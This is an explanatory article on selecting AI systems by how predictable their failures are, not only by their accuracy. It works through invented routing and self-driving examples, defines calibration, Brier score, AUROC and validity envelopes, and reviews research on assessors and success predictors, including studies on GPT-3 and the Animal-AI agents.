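# Choosing an AI system by how predictable its failures are, not only by its accuracy

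## What it means to predict an AI system's failures

People usually choose between AI systems by comparing their accuracy, the share of test inputs each system gets right. Accuracy does not measure whether anyone can tell in advance which inputs a system will get wrong, which matters to the people affected by its mistakes. Since about 2022, a fairly small group of researchers, many of them in Valencia and Cambridge, has studied this property, which they call predictability. They argue that a less accurate system can be the better choice if its failures are foreseeable, because its owner can avoid using it on the inputs it would get wrong.

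Imagine a consumer-advice office that receives 1,000 letters of complaint a month and wants software to route each one to the right department. (The setting comes from Zhou, Casares and colleagues, *Predictable artificial intelligence* (2026); the products and figures are invented.) The office is choosing between two vendors' systems, Alder and Birch. Alder routes 900 letters correctly, and its 100 mistakes are spread across all kinds of letters. Birch routes 850 correctly, but 142 of its 150 mistakes fall on the 200 letters that complain about more than one product, and 8 on the other 800.

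Each letter is an instance, which means a single input to the system. The result on an instance is valid if it is acceptable by a measure the office has picked, which here is whether the letter reaches the correct department. By that measure, Alder's accuracy is 90% and Birch's is 85%. The measure can be something other than correctness, such as safety. A company that screens every prompt to its chatbot for signs that the answer would be toxic is also predicting validity.

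A success predictor is anything that estimates the probability that a given system will succeed on a given instance. It can be a person, a trained model or a rule of thumb. For Birch, counting the products in the letter is enough. Based on past results, the chance of success is 99% for letters about one product (792 of 800) and 29% for letters about several (58 of 200). So the office accepts the one-product letters, meaning that it lets Birch handle them, and rejects the others. The share of instances it accepts is the coverage, in this case 80%. *PredictaBoard* (2025), a benchmark for language models, calls this the non-rejection rate.

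The office also needs an error tolerance, the largest share of errors it will allow among the accepted letters. If the tolerance is 2%, Birch passes, since 8 errors in 800 letters is 1%. Alder fails because the product count doesn't help separate its good letters from its bad ones, so about a tenth of any batch will be wrong. Unless someone finds a better predictor of Alder's errors, the office cannot let it handle any letters within that tolerance.

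Rejected letters go to a fallback, either a person or another system, or nobody handles them. If a clerk handles them without error, the only mistakes left are Birch's 8, compared with 100 if Alder handles every letter alone. But the clerk then has to route 200 letters, 58 of which Birch would have routed correctly. With no clerk, 200 people never get a reply, and Alder may be the better choice. All of this also assumes that next month's letters resemble last month's.

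Rejection differs from abstention, in which the system itself declines to answer. An office can reject letters even if Birch would have routed every one of them.

### Behaviour, validity and explanation

The office wants to predict when a system will fail. "Predictable" ordinarily describes a system's behaviour, meaning that we can guess its next action, but this is neither necessary nor sufficient for predicting its failures. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a router that sends every complaint to the same department. Its behaviour is easy to predict, but to know which letters it gets right, one must know which letters belong in that department, and that is the routing problem the office bought software to solve. The example suggests that a simple system's failures are not always foreseeable.

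Predicting whether an AI system will succeed doesn't require predicting exactly what it will do. Nobody can predict every braking point and lane change of a self-driving car on a mountain road, but its passengers only need to know whether it will get them there safely. Similarly, a customer who requests a wedding invitation or a marketing speech doesn't want text they could have predicted word for word, but it still makes sense to ask beforehand whether the result will be usable.

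Zhou and colleagues call the system's own task the base problem and the prediction of its success the "alt" problem. When a system *s* is given an instance *i*, its result has some validity *V*. Each level of validity has a true probability *p*ₛ(*V* | *i*), which the success predictor estimates as *p̂*ₛ(*V* | *i*). The predictor does not estimate the content of the output, but it may use that content as evidence. An anticipative predictor judges from the input alone, before the system runs, while a reactive one also sees the answer, like a content filter that inspects a reply before the user gets it. Neither kind can consult the correct answer, since, as *100 instances is all you need* (2024) points out, anyone who had it would not need to query the model.

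Zhou and colleagues use a standard distinction between two kinds of uncertainty to explain why validity should be easier to predict than behaviour. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness that no amount of knowledge removes, while epistemic uncertainty comes from limited information or too weak a model, and better predictors can reduce it. The exact course of a car journey depends on what dozens of other drivers happen to do, so most of the uncertainty about it is effectively aleatoric. Safe arrival depends less on those details, and whoever sets up the prediction can choose an indicator that is easier to foresee. Some chance remains, because another car may swerve without warning. Zhou and colleagues claim only that aleatoric uncertainty is "arguably smaller" for validity, and their comparison is qualitative. A system can also add randomness of its own. If a router picked one of five departments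 at random, the best any predictor could do before seeing the pick would be to give every letter a one-in-five chance of being routed correctly.

Explaining a failure also differs from predicting one, because explanation starts after the failure has happened. When a delivery robot loses a parcel, an engineer may reconstruct exactly why, and the field of explainable AI builds tools for that work. Zhou and colleagues care about whether someone could have foreseen the loss. Suppose the office learns that Alder sent a letter to the mortgage department because the complainant lived in a street called Bank House Lane. That explanation may be true and may help the vendor with repairs, but it won't help the office predict tomorrow's misrouted letters if each goes wrong through a different accident of wording. The office can, however, use the product count to predict Birch's failures without knowing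 why Birch has trouble with letters about several products. A language model can also produce an explanation that sounds human but has little to do with how it reached its answer.

### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration and discrimination are two separate measures of how good a success predictor is. A predictor is well calibrated if its probabilities match the actual success rates, so about 80% of the letters given an 80% chance of success should succeed. Discrimination is how well the predictor ranks successes above failures, which depends only on the order of the probabilities.

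Suppose Birch routes two letters correctly and two incorrectly. A predictor estimates the probability of success at 0.99 and 0.98 for the correct pair, and 0.96 and 0.95 for the incorrect pair. The ranking is perfect, but the probabilities are badly off, since they average 0.97 for a batch in which half the letters fail. An office that accepts everything at 0.95 or above would accept all four. If it had checked the predictor against past results and moved the cut-off to 0.97, it would have accepted only the two that Birch routed correctly. Poor calibration can often be repaired in this way, by relabelling the scale. It is harder to fix a predictor that is well calibrated but can't rank the letters. A predictor that outputs 0.85 for every letter is perfectly calibrated for Birch, which succeeds 85% of the time, but it is useless for deciding which letters to withhold.

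Researchers usually report two numbers. The Brier score is the mean squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0:

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}(f_t - o_t)^2$$

Here *f* is the forecast, *o* is the outcome and *N* is the number of instances. Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect. Five letters are enough to calculate a score.

| Letter | Predicted probability of success | Outcome | Squared gap |
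|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | success (1) | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.8 | success (1) | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.7 | failure (0) | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.6 | success (1) | 0.16 |
| 5 | 0.2 | failure (0) | 0.04 |

The gaps add up to 0.74, and dividing by five gives a Brier score of 0.148. Two thirds of the total comes from letter 3, the one confident mistake. The Brier score is a strictly proper scoring rule, which means that a predictor gets its best expected score only by outputting the true probability.

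AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of successes with predicted probabilities above a cut-off against the share of failures above it, as the cut-off is lowered. The area equals the chance that a randomly drawn success has a higher predicted probability than a randomly drawn failure, with ties counting half. The table holds three successes and two failures, so there are six pairs to compare. Letters 1 and 2 both outrank both failures, which gives four correctly ordered pairs. Letter 4, at 0.6, outranks letter 5 but not letter 3, which adds a fifth. The AUROC is therefore five out of six, or 0.83. Random ranking would give 0.5 on average, and perfect ranking would give 1.

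AUROC does not measure calibration. The overconfident predictor with the four letters has an AUROC of 1 but a Brier score of about 0.46, worse than the 0.25 it would get by answering 0.5 every time. The Brier score reflects both calibration and the ability to separate successes from failures, but it can mislead a buyer because it also depends on the system's accuracy. A predictor that outputs a system's success probability *p* for every instance has an expected Brier score of *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.09 for Alder and about 0.13 for Birch. Alder's score is better, although neither predictor distinguishes between letters. If Birch's predictor instead uses the product count, outputting 0.99 for one-product letters and 0.29 for the rest, its score drops to about 0.05. A Brier score therefore means little unless it is compared with the score of a constant guess on the same system.

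### Where the idea comes from

The earliest form of this idea is the classifier with a reject option, a program that sorts inputs into categories but may decline to sort some of them. Chow (1957) treated the machine reading of printed characters as a problem in statistical decision theory and gave separate weights to errors, rejections and correct readings. The best design then depends on how much worse a misread character is than a rejected one. *Learning with Rejection* credits Chow with the first study of the trade-off between errors and rejections. It also mentions fallbacks for rejected inputs, such as further tests for a patient or a customer representative who takes over from an automated telephone line.

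Chow's 1970 paper on the same trade-off contains the rule that people still teach. *Machine Learning Methods for Robust Artificial Intelligence* (Dietterich, 2021) summarizes it as setting a target accuracy of 1 − ε and rejecting any input whose most probable category has a probability below 1 − ε. This is stricter than an error tolerance because it applies to each input, while a tolerance applies to the average. With a tolerance of 2%, the office could mix about 11 letters on several products in with Birch's 800 and still expect to stay within the limit, though each of the 11 would more likely than not go to the wrong place. Chow's rule would reject all 11. The rule is optimal only if the classifier's probabilities are the true ones.

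Hernández-Orallo, Schellaert and Martínez-Plumed (2022), in *Training on the Test Set*, moved the judgement out of the system and into a separate model. Their title plays on a cardinal sin of machine learning, which is to train a system on the questions that will later test it. They proposed to train a second model on the first one's test results. Evaluators normally boil those results down to an average and throw the detail away; the detail shows which instances the system got right and which it got wrong, and a learning algorithm can look for the pattern. They called the second model an assessor and wrote it as a conditional probability estimator:

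$$\hat{R}(r \mid \pi, \mu) \approx \Pr(R(\pi, \mu) = r)$$

Here π describes the system, μ the problem it faces, and *r* a possible score. *Beyond the high score* (2025) notes that if the score is simply right or wrong, the assessor only has to estimate the probability of a correct answer. Because π is an input, one assessor can cover many systems, though developers can also build one for a single system. According to *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), almost any standard classifier can be used as an assessor, from a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) to a fine-tuned language model. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues wanted every deployed AI system to come with its own assessor.

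The proposal had a practical use almost immediately with large language models, because each query to them costs money. In *Reject Before You Run* (2022), Zhou, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues asked whether a much smaller external model could predict from the prompt whether a large model would succeed, so that users wouldn't pay for wrong answers. This is the simplest form of anticipative prediction because it happens before the large model runs, whereas a classifier that applies Chow's rule has to process an input before it can reject it.

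The name came a year later, in *Predictable Artificial Intelligence*, a preprint first posted in October 2023 and the forerunner of the January 2026 journal article. The preprint grouped this work with several related strands as one research area and placed it between two older aims. Software engineers try to prove a program correct for all inputs, which is out of reach for general-purpose AI. In machine learning, the weaker aim is a system that is probably correct, meaning correct on average. A predictably valid system may fail often, as long as someone can predict where it will fail.

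The journal version also formally defines unpredictability as the lowest expected loss, measured for instance by the Brier score, that any predictor within a given budget can reach. The budget covers the data, features, computing power and type of model that the predictor may use. Alder's mistakes are unpredictable to an office that can only count products. A predictor that reads the whole letter might find a pattern in them, and Alder would then count as more predictable without having changed.

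Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues turned the definition into a benchmark, *PredictaBoard* (Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics, 2025). It scores a language model and its assessor as a pair, by how much of the work the pair must reject at various error tolerances. Teams can therefore compete with either a new model or a better assessor for an existing one.

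## The argument for preferring the more predictable system

Zhou and colleagues begin their case with six imaginary self-driving cars. All six have an expected validity of 62.5%, which roughly means that each completes that share of its journeys safely, so a buyer who compares averages has no reason to prefer one. The cars differ in where they fail. One fails on winding roads but not straight ones, and another can handle bends but fails in fog. The failures of two more depend on a combination of bends and fog, which a simple formula can still describe. Describing the failures of the last two would take a much more complicated formula, if they follow a pattern at all.

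In *Not a Number* (2022), Burnell, Burden and colleagues compare two cars with similar success rates. One is nearly perfect in good visibility but struggles on winding roads in heavy fog, while the other copes with most weather but occasionally crashes for no apparent reason. They object to summing up a system in a single number, because an average depends on which tests go into it. If an agent passes 50 of 100 navigation trials and the testers add 1,000 trials with the goal right in front of it, its success rate rises to about 95%, though it navigates no better.

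Zhou and colleagues use the six cars to support a weak claim, that "all else being equal, more predictable AI systems are preferable". An owner who can foresee failures may leave the car at home on bad days, and if she doesn't, she is no worse off than the owner of an unpredictable car with the same average. But "all else" includes many things, among them how failures are distributed. If a car model tends to fail in fog, its failures fall mostly on people who live in foggy valleys, and every car of that model there is at risk on the same days. Someone who cares about how failures are shared out might prefer them to be scattered across people and days.

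The abstract of the same article contains the stronger claim that predictability is crucial for trust, liability, control, alignment and safety, and "thus should be prioritised over performance". The example of six equally accurate cars can't support that claim, because choosing among them doesn't require giving up any performance.

### An example with unequal accuracy

In an invented example, a transport operator must choose between two driving systems for 1,000 trips, 700 by day and 300 by night. System A is right on 90% of trips, and its errors occur at random. System B is right on 80% of trips overall, with 99% by day and about 36% by night.

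| | Trips | A's errors | B's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 700 | 70 | 7 |
| Night | 300 | 30 | 193 |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 | 200 |

B makes twice as many errors as A if each system drives every trip, but 7 to A's 70 if each drives only by day. The operator needs just a clock to know when not to use B, but has no such rule for A, as with Alder.

This gain requires giving up 300 night trips, 107 of which B would have completed. An operator who owned both systems could use A at night and have 37 errors in total across all 1,000 trips.

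Whether B is less accurate overall depends on the timetable. If more than about 86% of the trips ran by day, B would be the more accurate system. Burnell and colleagues objected to single averages for this reason. An operator should therefore compare accuracies on the trips the system will actually drive.

### Three definitions

Zhou and colleagues express the trade-off with three formal definitions. The first is expected validity, the quantity that AI developers have traditionally tried to maximize:

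$$\mathbb{V}(p,\mathcal{E}) = \mathbb{E}_{e\sim\mathcal{E}}\left[\int v\, p(v\mid e)\,dv\right]$$

The letter *e* stands for a combination of an instance, a system and a user, here a trip, a car and a passenger. The script $\mathcal{E}$, which Zhou and colleagues call an ecosystem, is the distribution of these combinations, or how often each one occurs. As before, *p* is the true probability of each level of validity *v*. The integral averages over the levels of validity, and the outer $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the combinations. When a trip either succeeds (1) or fails (0), the expression reduces to the average chance of success, 0.9 for A and 0.8 for B. The formula includes the user because the same journey can suit one passenger and not another. Zhou and colleagues imagine a passenger who has been sick on winding roads before but asks for the shortest way home after a heavy dinner.

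The second is unpredictability, the lowest loss that a predictor budget allows:

$$\mathbb{Q} = \min_{\hat p\in\mathcal{F}_b}\ \mathbb{E}\big[S(\hat p(V\mid e),\,v)\big]$$

Here $\hat p$ is a success predictor, $\mathcal{F}_b$ is the family of predictors within the budget *b*, and *S* is a loss such as the Brier score. The average is over the combinations *e* in the ecosystem and their actual results *v*, and the minimum selects the best predictor in the family. In the car example, *b* is the number of features allowed in a logistic regression, a standard formula for turning features into a probability. One feature is enough for the cars that fail only on bends or only in fog. The cars whose failures depend on both need two, and the last pair remain unpredictable under any small model of this kind.

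Whether A or B is more predictable depends on the predictor's budget. With no features, a predictor must output the same number for every trip, and the best expected Brier score is 0.09 for A and 0.16 for B, so B is less predictable. If the predictor also knows whether it is day or night, B's loss falls to about 0.076, while A's stays at 0.09 because A's errors are unrelated to the time of day. Nearly all of B's remaining loss comes from night trips, because knowing that it is night doesn't determine whether B will fail.

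$\mathbb{Q}$ can mislead a buyer because the Brier score also depends on accuracy. If A were right on 93% of trips, with its errors still random, its unpredictability would be about 0.065. That is lower than B's, even though only B would have 700 trips with an error rate of 1%. This problem doesn't affect the comparison of the six cars because they all have the same average accuracy.

The validity envelope comes closer to what the operator needs. It is the largest part of the ecosystem, written $\mathcal{E}^{\omega,\sigma}$, that meets two conditions:

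$$\mathbb{V}(\hat p,\mathcal{E}^{\omega,\sigma})\ \ge\ \omega \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[S(\hat p(V\mid e),\,v)\big]\ \le\ \sigma$$

The number ω is the lowest average validity the operator will accept inside the envelope, and σ is the highest average prediction loss they will accept there. The first condition uses the predictor's estimate $\hat p$ rather than the true *p*, so the second is needed to limit the error in that estimate. With ω at 0.99 and σ at 0.01, B's day trips qualify because their predicted validity is 0.99 and their loss is 0.0099. Adding a single night trip would lower the average predicted validity below ω, so B's envelope is the 700 day trips. A's envelope is empty because an accurate predictor of A outputs 0.9 for every trip.

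The definition has a gap, however. Suppose that details nobody can observe settle each trip's outcome in advance, and that a predictor outputs 0.99 for every trip by A. The 900 trips on which A succeeds would then satisfy both conditions, although nobody could identify them before setting off. Zhou and colleagues give a more practical rule when they discuss trade-offs. It accepts a combination *e* if $\hat p(V=1\mid e)\ge\tau$, where τ is a chosen threshold, and then checks that the accepted combinations succeed at a rate of at least τ. The predictor's outputs determine which combinations are accepted, so trips can't be selected by their outcomes. With a threshold of 0.99, the predictor above would accept all 1,000 trips and fail the check, because their success rate is only 0.9.

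### What the paper supports

Zhou and colleagues support the weak claim well. For the strong claim they give five reasons, each based on a goal they think predictability serves. Passengers trust a self-driving car because they can judge from the weather and the road whether it will cope, not because they understand its software. Liability depends on whether someone could have foreseen the harm by any diligent method. Control suffers if a human driver must take over in difficult conditions but can't tell early enough that those conditions are coming. Keeping a system aligned with its user requires someone to anticipate whether a request will turn out well for that user. Safety requires running the system only where the risk of harm is known to be low.

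These are reasons to regard predictability as necessary, but they don't determine how much accuracy to give up for it. Brakes are also necessary in a car, but that doesn't make their quality more important than every other property.

The rest of the paper doesn't close this gap. Zhou and colleagues show that validity and predictability are different quantities, and they recommend looking for the pair of system and predictor with the best trade-off between the two, without giving either priority. Their formal section is neutral, since one can compute $\mathbb{V}$ and $\mathbb{Q}$ without preferring either. They then describe seven scenarios, mostly from earlier studies, which are evidence that people or models can sometimes foresee success. But nobody in these scenarios picks a less accurate system over a more accurate one and counts the errors that follow. In the scenario nearest to practical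 use, researchers withheld tasks from versions of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, whenever the predicted chance of success was below 1%. Accuracy on the remaining tasks rose from 55.2% to 69.2%, but 1.5% of the correct answers were lost. Prediction helped here, but the researchers used the same systems throughout.

Zhou and colleagues repeat the call to prioritize predictable systems in their section on trade-offs, but in the next sentence they concede a tension with quality. They also seem to soften the claim in the caption to their picture of the six cars. In the preprint they asked which was "the most predictable and hence better", while in the journal version they ask only which scenarios are easily predictable. The strong claim is best read as a recommendation about where researchers should put their effort. It can be right as a rule for buyers, as the day-and-night example shows,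 but only under certain assumptions.

One premise is that the operator can foresee the failures with information available beforehand. The clock doesn't have to be perfect. If 15 night trips are misclassified as day trips, B's errors rise from 7 to about 17, and about 116 of the 300 would have to be misclassified before B's error rate matched A's. But 15 misclassified trips would already put B over the limit for an operator who tolerates at most 2% errors.

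Rejection also has to come before the harm. A reactive predictor can inspect a chatbot's answer and hold it back, but a car has to be stopped before it crashes. Even the day-and-night rule is complicated by trips that start in the late afternoon and may end in the dark. Zhou and colleagues allow for this in an appendix by replacing the single trip with the history of events so far and adding a prediction horizon. A predictor could then use the success of a car's last five trips to judge the next.

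The argument also assumes that the night passengers have another way to travel, or at least that leaving them at home does less harm than driving them badly. It also depends on B's pattern of failures staying the same. If a software update changed where B fails, the operator would keep trusting it by day because of old results.

### Why predictability cannot be the only goal

A car that crashes on every trip is perfectly predictable. The predictor outputs zero each time and is always right, so $\mathbb{Q}$ is 0, the same as for a car that never fails. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this. Predictability alone is therefore not enough to justify choosing a system.

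Less extreme cases have the same problem. Suppose B's vendor changed it to fail on every night trip instead of about two thirds of them. Its accuracy would drop from 80% to 69.3%, and its unpredictability from about 0.076 to 0.007, because the outcome of every night trip would be known in advance. A contest judged on $\mathbb{Q}$ would reward the vendor for damaging the product. An operator who used B at night would lose 107 successful trips, while one who used it only during the day would notice no difference.

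Zhou and colleagues therefore propose looking for a Pareto frontier between validity and predictability. A system is on the frontier if no other candidate is at least as good on both measures and better on one. This removes some poor choices, but not the car that always crashes. If the candidates are A, B and that car, all three are on the frontier, because neither A nor B has an unpredictability as low as 0. Someone still has to decide how much validity a given gain in predictability is worth. Setting a minimum validity above zero, like the ω in the envelope, excludes the always-crashing car because none of its trips meet the minimum. Zhou and colleagues also suggest using the area under the accuracy-rejection curve, which combines high validity and low rejection in one figure.

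The journal article illustrates the difference between validity and predictability with four imaginary complaint routers. The constant router sends every complaint to the same department and is right for 15% of them. The random router picks among five departments with equal probability. The optimal router is always right, and the pessimal router is always wrong. The article gives each router an accuracy and a predictability, but two of the predictability figures don't fit the definition in the surrounding text.

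Under that definition, predictability is the probability that the best predictor in a chosen family correctly anticipates whether the router will be right. Zhou and colleagues take the family to be all computable predictors and report 0.20 for the random router. But that router is wrong 80% of the time, so a predictor that always answers "wrong" would be correct equally often. They report 0.70 for the constant router, although always answering "wrong" would be correct for 85% of complaints.

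| Router | Accuracy | Printed predictability | Best single guess, share correct | Best constant forecast, Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.13 |
| Random | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| Optimal | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Pessimal | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

The last two columns follow from the accuracies alone. Zhou and colleagues assume that 30% of the uncertainty in the task is irreducible, and so treat 0.70 as a ceiling on predictability. That could limit how often anyone names the right department, but it can't limit how well one predicts success, since the optimal and pessimal routers exceed 0.70 in the same table. The 0.20 would be correct if it measured how often one could guess which department the random router will pick. That is a prediction of behaviour, which Zhou and colleagues distinguish elsewhere from validity.

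Their conclusion still holds if one measures predictability by the Brier score. A predictor can improve on the constant router's 0.13 by learning which complaints belong in the chosen department, but it cannot get below 0.16 for the random router, whatever it learns before the router picks. The share of correct guesses shows this difference poorly, because a predictor that always answers "wrong" scores well but would have the office reject every letter.

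### Two agents in the Animal-AI Olympics

Zhou and colleagues take their examples of real systems from the 2019 Animal-AI Olympics, a competition in which developers entered programs that steer an agent around a simulated three-dimensional arena. The organizers tested the programs on 300 unseen tasks inspired by research on animal cognition. Burnell and colleagues reanalysed the results of 68 agents on 99 of the simplest tasks, in which the agent had to reach a reward in an open space. They labelled each task with features that ought to matter (the size of the reward, its distance, and whether it was in front of the agent or behind) and features that ought not to (its colour, and whether it was on the left or the right). Then they plotted each agent's success rate on a grid of reward size against distance.

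Two agents, Sparklemotion and Juohmaru, had similar success rates but very different grids of results. Juohmaru did well when the reward was large and close, and its limits elsewhere were predictable. Sparklemotion's successes and failures were scattered across its grid. Burnell and colleagues concluded that Juohmaru's predictability may make it the more desirable agent to deploy.

In the 2026 article, Zhou and colleagues describe the same pair differently, writing that Sparklemotion was more accurate than Juohmaru but much less predictable, and that a plot of accuracy against predictability "could" show Juohmaru to be preferable. The difference matters because agents with equal success rates illustrate only the weak claim, while a less accurate Juohmaru would be an example of the strong one. Neither text gives the two success rates, so we can't tell how much accuracy would be lost by choosing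 Juohmaru. Nobody deployed the agents and compared the results.

Burnell and colleagues also tested how well the task features predict success across all 68 agents, setting aside a quarter of the results to stand in for deployment. Predicting from the overall success rate gave a Brier score of 0.248. Using each agent's average lowered it to 0.176, and a decision-tree model that used the agent's identity and the three relevant features lowered it to 0.154. More of the improvement came from the agent's identity than from the task features, though the features cut the share of wrong predictions from 33.6% to 20.6%. These figures pool all the agents, so they don't show how predictable any one of them was.

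A high-scoring agent called Ironbar succeeded almost everywhere on its grid. If a candidate like that is available, the buyer may not have to give up accuracy to get predictability.

Sparklemotion was also less erratic than it looked on its first grid. Burnell and colleagues plotted its results by the position of the reward and found that it did much better on one side than on the other (they report the left as better in the main text and the right in the appendix). They had classed the side as irrelevant because it shouldn't affect how hard a reward is to reach. An owner who knew about this quirk could have foreseen some of the failures that looked random on the grid of size and distance.

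## Building a success predictor for each candidate

In the complaint-letter example, the office already knew that Birch has trouble with letters about several products. A real buyer has to find such a pattern in each candidate's test results, or train a model to find it. The usual steps are to collect results, split them, choose features, train the predictor, calibrate it, and check it on new instances.

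### From test results to a checked predictor

Suppose the office has 3,000 old letters and knows where each should have gone. It runs Alder and Birch on all of them and keeps one record per letter and system, with the text, the system's version, and whether the letter reached the right department. If a system can give different answers to the same input, one run gives only a rough estimate of its success rate on that input. For a letter that a system routes correctly 80% of the time, an estimate from 5 runs has a standard error of about 0.18, and one from 50 runs about 0.06. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) tried to predict whether language models would solve mathematics and coding problems. To estimate success rates in mathematics, they ran the smaller models 50 times on each problem, but the largest only 5 times because of the expense.

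The records are misleading if the system was trained on the same instances, since it will do better on them than on new ones. A lower success rate on recent instances is a warning sign. To guard against this problem, Lugoloobi and colleagues split their coding problems by date, around each model's release. The instances should also resemble the work the system will do. One predictor that they trained on grade-school word problems had an AUROC of 0.54, barely above chance, on harder competition problems. When they trained a predictor for the same model on competition problems, it reached 0.85 there.

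Collecting results is often the largest expense. *100 instances is all you need* proposes training one assessor on the results of many language models, so that each new model needs to be tested on only a few instances.

The office then divides its letters into three sets, say 1,800 for training the predictor, 600 for choosing between versions of it (the validation set) and 600 for the final test. Each letter must be in the same set for both systems. Zhou and colleagues followed this rule in *Reject Before You Run*, where one predictor covered 26 models. If one model's result on a prompt were in the training set and another's result on the same prompt were in the test set, the predictor could score well by memorizing which prompts are hard. Near-duplicates cause the same problem, so two letters from one customer about one broken kettle should go in the same set. A leak like this produces a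 good test score that drops sharply when new letters arrive.

The next step is to choose the features, which are the facts about each instance that the predictor may use. Zhou and colleagues used simple ones, such as whether a piece of text starts with a digit or contains an @ sign, along with facts about the model. When they left out both the model's identity and its size, AUROC fell from about 0.91 to 0.87. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* describes predictors that start from ratings of what each task demands. If the features carry no information about success, AUROC stays near 0.5 and the Brier score is no better than that of a constant guess. A suspiciously good score may mean that the predictor relies on a feature that won't be available in use. For instance, the clerks' notes on the old letters might reveal which ones went astray, but a new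 letter has no notes.

A standard classifier is usually enough for the predictor. Trying many versions and keeping the one with the best validation score is risky, because some versions score well by luck. Lugoloobi and colleagues searched over every layer of each model, several positions in the prompt and eight settings that control how closely the predictor fits its data. In one case, the selected predictor had an AUROC of 0.92 on the validation set and 0.63 on the test set. The search may have favored a predictor that matched chance patterns in the validation set, or the two sets may have differed in some other way. Either way, a buyer who saw only the validation score would have badly overrated the predictor.

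Calibration comes after training and needs data that the predictor did not train on. Platt scaling converts the predictor's scores into probabilities by fitting an S-shaped curve, while isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases. The office can check whether either is necessary by grouping letters by predicted probability. If the candidate succeeds on only 75% of the letters with predictions around 0.9, the predictor is overconfident.

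The last step is to run the chosen predictor once on the test set and compare it with simple alternatives, such as a constant guess or a predictor that knows only the length of the letter. The office should count the failures in the test set as well as the instances. Lugoloobi and colleagues tested one predictor on 30 problems from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition. The model solved 28 of them, so the AUROC rested on 2 failures, or 56 pairs of a success and a failure. They report the AUROC as 0.286 in one place and 0.375 in another, which correspond to 16 and 21 correctly ordered pairs. Moving one failure from the bottom of the ranking to the top would change the AUROC by 0.5. One failure would matter much less in the office's test set, since its 600 letters should include about 60 failures by Alder and 90 by Birch.

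### An early case: GPT-3 and untidy data

*Reject Before You Run* shows the whole procedure on a small scale. Its models are now outdated, but its published counts let a reader follow each step of the calculation. Zhou and colleagues used results from four versions of GPT-3 and 22 Google models on 119 tasks of converting dates, email addresses, telephone numbers and similar data into a standard format. Each prompt contained up to ten worked examples, and an answer counted as correct only if it matched the target exactly. The predictor was a random forest of 100 decision trees, which needs roughly 1,400 simple comparisons per prediction, whereas the largest GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters.

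The following counts come from applying the cut-off mentioned earlier, a 1% predicted chance of success, to the GPT-3 part of the test set.

| | GPT-3 wrong | GPT-3 right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 5,114 | 226 | 5,340 |
| Accepted | 6,004 | 13,481 | 19,485 |
| Total | 11,118 | 13,707 | 24,825 |

Accuracy is the number of right answers divided by the total, first for all instances and then for the accepted ones:

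$$\frac{13{,}707}{24{,}825}=55.2\%\qquad\qquad\frac{13{,}481}{19{,}485}=69.2\%$$

The rule avoided 46% of the failures (5,114 of 11,118). It also rejected 226 of the 13,707 correct answers, or 1.65%, though Zhou and colleagues report about 1.5%. They also report a test set of 24,604 instances, slightly fewer than the table contains. Accuracy rose because GPT-3 was right on only 4.2% of the rejected instances. Rejecting the same number at random would have left accuracy at about 55.2%.

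The 4.2% also shows that the predictor was miscalibrated, since it had put every one of those instances below 1%. And 69.2% is still a poor result for anyone who needs reliable answers, as 6,004 failures got through. The rule was useful mainly for saving money, because it removed about a fifth of the queries with little loss.

Part of the prediction problem was probably easy because the predictor could use the number of worked examples in each prompt. The largest GPT-3 answered correctly about 56% of the time with one example and nearly 90% with ten. That number would not help predict success for a user who always supplies ten examples.

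Zhou and colleagues compared the random forest with GPT-3's own confidence, measured as the probability the model assigned to its answer. GPT-3's confidence was slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.929 against 0.916 and a Brier score of 0.110 against 0.135. About three quarters of the gap in Brier score came from calibration, which they thought isotonic regression might fix. But GPT-3 had to produce an answer before its confidence was available, so that method could not avoid the query.

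### What the predictor can see

A classifier on text embeddings needs the least access to the candidate system. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, with similar lists for texts with similar content. The classifier learns which kinds of text the system tends to fail on. It works for any system whose past results are available, including one that the buyer can reach only through a vendor's website, and it costs little to run. *PredictaBoard* uses this design for its baselines, with four ways of turning text into numbers and three classifiers. One of the classifiers, XGBoost, which builds decision trees that correct one another's errors, showed signs of poor calibration. The main weakness is that the text may not contain the reason for a failure. If Alder's errors come from quirks of its internal workings, it can handle one letter correctly and fail on another with a nearly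 identical embedding.

#### Stated confidence and other self-ratings

A buyer can also ask the system itself how likely it is to be right. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested two ways of doing this. In the first, a model proposes an answer and then estimates the probability that the answer is true, which makes it a reactive predictor. Calibration was encouraging across a range of tasks. In the second, they trained models to estimate the probability that they know the answer before proposing one. That estimate rose, as it should, when the prompt included relevant source material or a hint towards solving a mathematical problem. It partly carried over to new kinds of tasks but was poorly calibrated on them, so a buyer would have to recalibrate it on their own instances.

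*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (Zhou et al.) raises several objections to relying on a system's estimates of its own success. Later training on human preferences can damage the system's calibration. Training a system to predict its own success may also make it worse at its main task, because the two goals can conflict. And a system's estimate draws only on what that system has learned, while an external predictor can use other systems' results on the same instance.

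Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, examined whether confidence is the right thing to ask a model about. After each answer, they prompted the model to rate seven things from 1 to 10, including its confidence, the effort the task required and its ability to do it. They took the alternatives to confidence from a psychological theory of how people appraise situations. They tested 12 language models on 38 tasks in eight domains, including coding, science and moral judgement. They treat the ratings purely as signals and do not claim that the models have real insight into themselves.

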